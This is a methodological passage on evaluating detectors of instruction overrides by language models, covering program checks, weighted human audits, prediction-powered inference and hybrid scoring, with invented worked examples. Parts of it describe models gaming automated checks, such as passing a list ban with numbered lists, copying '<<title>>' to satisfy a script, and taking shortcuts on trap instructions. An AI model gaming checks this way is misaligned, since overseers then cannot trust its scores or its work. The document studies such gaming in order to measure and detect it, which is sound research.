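All of these formulas assume that each response has a true label, even if nobody knows it. That assumption is reasonable for many diseases, because a biopsy or a later operation can show that both a new test and its usual reference were wrong about a patient. But no such procedure can settle whether criticism that opens with a compliment is "blunt".

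Some medical reference diagnoses are also judgments, which makes them a closer comparison. *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic scales for a syndrome in Chinese medicine* concerns syndromes that practitioners identify by observing and questioning the patient, and experts often disagree about them. The study treats the experts' diagnosis as an imperfect measure of the patient's true status. Researchers can treat an annotator's label the same way when the annotator overlooks a word or misremembers the instruction, but two annotators may also disagree because the instruction has two reasonable readings.

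Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user asks for blunt criticism and a strict reading of that instruction counts 1,000 responses as overrides. In 200 of them, the only fault is a polite first sentence, which a more lenient reading accepts. If a detector flags 80 of those 200 and 600 of the other 800, its sensitivity is 68% on the strict reading and 75% on the lenient one. The 80 flags are correct on the strict reading and false alarms on the lenient one. Neither set of labels contains errors to correct, so the researcher has to choose a reading before labelling or report both results.

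## Combining program checks with human judgments

Researchers can also keep both a program label and a human label for each response, and study the cases where the two differ.

A second label can change which of two methods looks better. To prevent the loss of quality that comes with training on program checks, Yoon and colleagues developed a method called CALIF. It adds a small bonus for meeting a constraint if the response would also be a fairly probable answer to the request without the constraint. The table compares it with ordinary training, averaged over their five set-ups:

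| | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Ordinary training on the checks | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Ordinary training scores ten points higher than CALIF on the program's label, but anyone who also wants a useful answer would probably choose CALIF. Ordinary training lowered quality by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training, so the program's label didn't change. A judge model rated the quality, so this result supports using a second label, but not specifically a human one.

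Having both program and human labels helps explain a detector's apparent mistakes. If the detector flags a response that passed the program check, the flag counts as a false alarm under the program label. But if an annotator finds that the response ignored the instruction's intent, the detector was right and the check is flawed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls responses that pass a check but fail the task "accepted errors", and uses labels from audits of some responses to correct a model's training.

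Adding human judgments to program checks means that people have more to read for every new model. Researchers also get two sets of results and may be tempted to report the more flattering one, so they should choose the main measure before the test. Instructions that no program can check still need a separate sample for people to label.

### Auditing the program's labels

People don't need to read every response. An audit can go as follows:

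1. The researcher runs the program and the detector on everything and saves the results.
2. Annotators receive all the responses that failed the check and a random sample of those that passed, in mixed order. They see neither the detector's score nor the program's verdict.
3. They judge whether each response followed the intent. To decide whether a failure is an override, they also see what the model writes without the instruction and how it does on an ability check.
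4. The researcher weights the sampled passes so that they represent all the passes.
5. The report gives results for each type of instruction as well as the total.

Annotators should judge passes as carefully as failures. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks too accurate if researchers use a better reference for positive results than for negative ones. In one study of lung scans for blood clots, 74 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans didn't have the standard examination of their arteries, and the researchers instead relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Sending failures to trained annotators and passes to a judge model would create the same problem.

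In an invented example, 200 of 2,000 responses fail the check. People judge all 200, plus 300 of the 1,800 passes:

| | Responses | Judged | Overrides found | Found and flagged by the detector | Weight | Estimated overrides | Estimated overrides flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the check | 200 | 200 | 170 | 153 | 1 | 170 | 153 |
| Passed the check | 1,800 | 300 | 60 | 18 | 6 | 360 | 108 |
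| Total | 2,000 | 500 | 230 | 171 | | 530 | 261 |

Each sampled pass represents 1,800 / 300 = 6 passes, so the 60 overrides in the sample become 360. Chance could have put more or fewer of them in the sample. The 95% interval is

1,800 × (0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 300)) ≈ 280 to 440

The detector also flags 3 of the 30 failures that people didn't confirm, so its sensitivity on program labels is (153 + 3) / 200 = 78%. On human labels, its weighted sensitivity is 261 / 530, or about 49%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 58%. Leaving out the weights would give 171 / 230 = 74%, which overstates sensitivity almost as much as the program labels do.

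The audit also changes the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector flags 24 of the 240 sampled passes that are not overrides. Its false-alarm rate is (18 + 24) / 300 = 14% using the program labels, and (3 + 6 × 24) / (30 + 6 × 240) = 10% after the audit, because some of the apparent false alarms were actual overrides.

The totals can still hide a large difference between types of instruction. Suppose half the responses come from prompts that ban a word and half from prompts that ban lists. The list check searches only for bullet symbols, so numbered lists pass.

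| | Word ban | List ban |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people confirmed | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Overrides among the sampled passes | 10 of 150 | 50 of 150 |
| Confirmed failures flagged | 84 | 69 |
| Sampled overrides flagged | 7 | 11 |
| Other failures flagged | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity on program labels | 85% | 71% |
| Sensitivity after the audit | 84% | 36% |

The program labels are adequate for testing the detector on word bans but badly wrong for list bans.

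Similar sampling is useful wherever a simple filter handles far more text than people can read. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested it for estimating the share of toxic comments that a keyword filter catches.

Neyman allocation is a more efficient way to count overrides than judging every failure. It divides a fixed number of human labels among groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its human verdicts. In the example, about 45 of the 500 labels would go to failures and 455 to passes. But judging all 200 failures also shows what the program wrongly rejects and provides more confirmed overrides for comparing detectors.

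### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general way to correct many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. For an average, such as the share of responses that are overrides, their estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here f is the automatic label, y is the trusted label, N is the number of cases with only an automatic label, and n is the number with both. The first term is the average automatic label. The second term is how far off the automatic labels are, on average, in the n cases with both. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the rectifier.

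Suppose people judge 400 randomly chosen responses, and another 20,000 have only program labels. In both groups, 10% fail the check. Among the 400, people find 72 overrides that passed the check and judge that 6 responses that failed it are not overrides. The rectifier is (6 − 72) / 400 = −16.5%, so the estimated share of overrides is 10% + 16.5% = 26.5%. To estimate a detector's sensitivity, the researcher can apply the same correction to the share of responses that are overrides and are flagged by the detector, then divide the result by the estimated share of overrides.

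The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

In the example, this gives 26.5% plus or minus 4.0 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give plus or minus 4.3, so the 20,000 program labels narrow the margin very little, because the program misses about two-thirds of the overrides and predicts the human labels poorly. More accurate predictions can reduce the number of human labels needed by much more. To show that more than 20% of galaxies in a survey have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with a computer-vision model's predictions and 449 without them.

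If the automatic labels predict the human labels poorly, using them can widen the interval. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore added a parameter that sets how heavily the estimate relies on the automatic labels, from full use to none. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied this approach to comparisons of machine translation systems and found that the share of human labels it saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. The same reasoning applies to a single average. In the invented example, the program and human labels have a correlation of 0.44, so the approach would save about 20% of the human labels.

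The method makes no assumption about how accurate the program's labels are, but it does make assumptions about how the researcher collects the data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The cases with human labels must be a random sample of the population that the program's labels cover. If people judge every response that fails the program check but only a sixth of those that pass, this requirement isn't met, and the researcher needs a version of the method that weights cases by their known chance of selection. If annotators skip responses because they are hard to judge, even an estimate based only on human labels can be biased.

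A program check must also be developed without the human labels used to correct its output. If a researcher repairs a program after reading 400 responses and then measures its errors on the same 400, the program will look more accurate than it is, so the researcher needs new human labels after the repair. Song and colleagues found that this kind of reuse, which they call double-dipping, made intervals too narrow in a dataset of house prices.

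For a simple pass-or-fail check, the correction adds nothing to a weighted audit, because all the sampled passes have the same program label and it can't distinguish between them. A numerical score, such as a judge model's confidence, can do more because it can be used to divide the passes into groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on datasets that already had complete human labels, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. In their eight tests on human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher when they sampled without these groups. With ten groups, even the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5% across all the datasets. They therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted human average.

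*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge model's sensitivity and specificity on a set that people have also labelled, then uses those rates to adjust the judge's results on other data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats this correction and prediction-powered inference as two approaches to the same measurement problem. These studies estimate how well models perform, and none tests a detector of overrides.

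A comparison of two detectors should use the same human-labelled responses for both. Gao and colleagues found that comparing translation systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient.

### Errors, rare overrides and unclear cases

Annotators make mistakes and don't always agree, so an audit replaces one imperfect standard with another. The weights also multiply the annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly called 5% of the obedient passes overrides, about 12 of the 60 overrides in the sample would be errors, and the estimated number of overrides among all the passes would be about 72 too high.

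A second annotator can rejudge part of the sample to show how common such mistakes are. That part should include responses that the first annotator cleared, or the check will find only one kind of error. Annotators can also see the program's word count after giving their first verdict, so they can correct a mistake without the count influencing that verdict. The audit still measures what careful readers would conclude, so its result depends on the guidelines they follow.

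Rare overrides are harder to estimate. If only 1% of the passes were overrides, a sample of 300 would contain about three, and the 95% interval for the number of overrides among all 1,800 passes would run from about 4 to 52. To estimate the number to within a quarter of its true value, annotators would have to find about 60 overrides by reading about 6,000 passes from a larger set. At roughly $2.50 per response, the cost for IF-RewardBench, this would cost $15,000, compared with $1,250 for the 500 judgments in the example. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which studies document searches, also warns that estimates of this type can be seriously biased when the sample is small and relevant documents are very rare or very common.

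A researcher can reduce the cost of human labeling by sampling more heavily from passes that a judge model flags as suspicious, but only if the judge's confidence is reliable. Liu and colleagues tried a similar rule on 19 question-answering systems. For one system, it halved the mean squared error. For another, it cut the number of labels in the highest-scoring group from 25 to 5, although people had rejected 23% of the answers there. The error for that system rose by 72%. Every group therefore needs a reasonable number of human labels, including the group that looks safe. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software that calculates how many trusted labels a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

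The third objection is that a majority vote hides whether annotators disagreed because someone made a mistake or because the instruction was ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking annotators for a single answer with letting them select every answer they consider reasonable. The second format records more information when the question is underspecified.

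A separate "unclear" label has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 of the 300 sampled passes are unclear, including 10 of the 60 that a majority had called overrides. The detector flags 2 of the 10 unclear passes that had been called overrides and 1 of the other 10. Its sensitivity is 249 / 470 = 53% if none of the unclear cases count as overrides, and 267 / 590 = 45% if they all do. Reporting both figures shows how much the estimate depends on how unclear cases are counted. Annotators should give a reason for each unclear label, since otherwise they can use it to avoid difficult decisions.

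### Hybrid scoring

Several recent projects use programs and judge models together without auditing either. *VerIF* (2025), a system for training models to follow instructions, checks length, format and keyword constraints with code and all other constraints with a judge model. It averages or multiplies the two results. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) divides constraints in much the same way. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, a language model writes either a short program or a yes-or-no question for a judge, depending on the constraint.

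Hybrid scoring lets researchers label more kinds of instruction, but each constraint still gets only one verdict. For the child's question about why things fall, code can check the length and the banned word while a judge model checks whether the language suits a child. If the code passes an answer containing "gravitational", there is no second verdict on that constraint to compare it with. Researchers therefore can't estimate from the final score how often the code or the judge is wrong.

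*IFDECORATOR* comes closer to a two-label scheme. It combines scripts with a judge's verdicts on qualities such as style, then asks the judge separately whether the whole response fulfils the user's intent. One prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, as in "<<title>>". A model can pass the script by copying "<<title>>" without writing a title, but the intent check should reject it. The response earns a reward only if it passes everything:

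reward = scripts passed AND criteria passed AND intent fulfilled

This formula discards any disagreement between the scripts and the intent check, which an audit would study. A reward of zero doesn't show which check failed, and an obedient response that a script wrongly rejects stays rejected. The developers could save each verdict separately, but they would still need people to label a sample, because the intent check is itself a judge model.

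The project does include one independent measure, which uses trap instructions that tempt a model to take known shortcuts and simple rules that count how often it does. With the intent check, the shortcut rate fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. The developers kept these rules out of the training reward so that the model couldn't learn to evade them. Researchers who train a probe on program labels should likewise use the audited responses only to test it.
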